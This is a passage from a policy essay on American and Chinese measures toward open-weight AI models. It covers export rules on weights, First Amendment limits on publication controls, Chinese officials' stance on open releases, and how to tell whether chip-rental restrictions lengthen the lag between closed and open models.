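A government could also restrict the publication of models without restricting training, but the United States has mostly chosen not to. The AI Diffusion Rule, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have required licences to export the weights of some very large closed-weight models, but not open-weight ones. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the bureau's reasoning that the benefits of publishing open weights "currently outweigh the risks". The November rule formally abolished even the control on closed weights, which officials had never enforced. The government's nominally voluntary review of frontier models reportedly also leaves out open-weight models.

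This is backwards if the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, but jurisdiction partly explains it. Most of the strongest American models are closed, and an American review couldn't stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing their models.

A compulsory review would also raise a constitutional question. The First Amendment protects speech, and American appeals courts have held that computer source code can count as speech. *The Open Weight Paradox* concludes that requiring permission to publish weights would face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test courts apply, but the case law is more mixed. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order concerned what the program did. Weights may have a weaker claim to protection than source code, since people neither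 write them nor can read them, but publishing them does let researchers communicate and test ideas. A court might well accept a narrow rule about models that can demonstrably help make a biological weapon and reject a general licensing system.

Americans who want models that foreign developers publish from abroad might be able to rely on the First Amendment, although the developers themselves can't. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before it would deliver communist political publications from abroad. The government has more freedom to restrict what runs on its own computers. Lawfare reports that Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, and that seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models. Neither the order nor the senators' request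 makes it harder for an attacker to get the weights.

China's government could do far more than chip restrictions to delay open-weight models, because it has power over the companies that publish them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that it hasn't decided what to do about them. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster infers from the release of Kimi K3 and its predecessors that officials didn't consider the risks unacceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because China already monitors its internet closely, but he thinks a threat to China's own computer systems might. When he wrote on 17 August, American and British testers still rated Chinese models well behind at hacking. Z.ai had announced the much stronger GLM-5.3 three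 days earlier, and its weights still came out.

Webster also gives a reason chip controls could encourage open releases. A company with few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware, and the company still gains attention, investors and recruits. Restrictions could therefore delay the next Chinese model but make it more likely to be open. If Moonshot had all the chips it wanted, it might keep its best models on its own servers and charge for them, as American companies do. This is plausible, though Webster also mentions other motives for open releases, such as winning influence abroad and putting pressure on the high prices of American models.

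### Whether restricting closed models sends users to open ones

Another objection concerns the June directive more than chips. When the United States cut foreigners off from Fable 5, it showed customers everywhere that they could lose a hosted model overnight. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana then advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that even the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models. Lawfare predicts lasting damage to trust.

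These statements come from companies with something to sell. They show how sellers expected customers to react, but they don't establish how many customers switched. The mechanism is still plausible, because a hospital or bank that has built its work around one model has good reason to want a copy nobody can withdraw. When honest users switch to open models, they lose the host's monitoring, and their money and attention go to the developers of those models.

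But more users for an existing open-weight model don't by themselves make the next one arrive sooner. That would happen only if the extra demand paid for more training, and free downloads earn the developer nothing. Chip controls also differ from the June directive because they restrict rivals' access to chips and leave customers of American models alone. The objection is therefore strong against sudden bans on popular hosted models and fairly weak against limits on renting chips. It applies to measures against distillation only if they start to exclude ordinary foreign customers.

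Just Security goes further, arguing that export controls may gain time and make it harder for an adversary to reach the frontier, but can't determine who leads in AI when developers worldwide build on one another's open models. That is a reason to expect a delay to end rather than to expect none, and Toner's adaptation buffer requires only a delay.

### What a real effect would look like

If the November rule works, the lag between closed and open-weight models should grow during 2027. Models released in the first months of the year will mostly have been trained before the 17 February deadline, so releases in the second half will be more informative. The release date of Kimi K4 would be an early sign. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so at the same pace it would release its next flagship in January 2027.

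Longer intervals between releases increase the average lag between open-weight models and the frontier. Suppose one company published the best open-weight model every six months, and each was three months behind the frontier on its release day. Just before the next release, the best open-weight model would be nine months behind, and the average lag would be six months. With a year between releases, the lag would grow from three months to fifteen and average nine. Other companies' releases would fill some of the gap, so a delay at Moonshot alone would matter much less than a slowdown at every Chinese developer. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind.

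Researchers would need scores from more than one model to detect an extra six months without a release, because that delay corresponds to about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the uncertainty in a single model's score has been larger than that.

A longer lag could have other causes. American companies might speed up as AI does more of their research, which would leave Chinese models further behind even if they kept improving at the same rate. Better defences against distillation could also lengthen the lag, as could a decision in Beijing to stop companies from publishing. The lag could also shorten even if the rule worked, because American companies might adopt the waiting periods Amodei has proposed.

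Comparing models and developers would help separate these explanations. If Chinese companies' hosted models kept pace while their open-weight models fell behind, the companies or their government would probably be choosing not to publish. If both fell behind, the cause would be something that affects development. A European company such as Mistral can buy as many chips as it can afford but may face the same barriers to distillation. If its models stayed as close to the frontier as before while Moonshot's and Z.ai's fell back, chips would be the more likely cause, though smaller budgets or different engineering choices could still explain part of the difference. The strongest evidence that chips were the cause would be if Chinese developers that had rented most of their chips abroad slowed down after February while those with large stocks at home did not.
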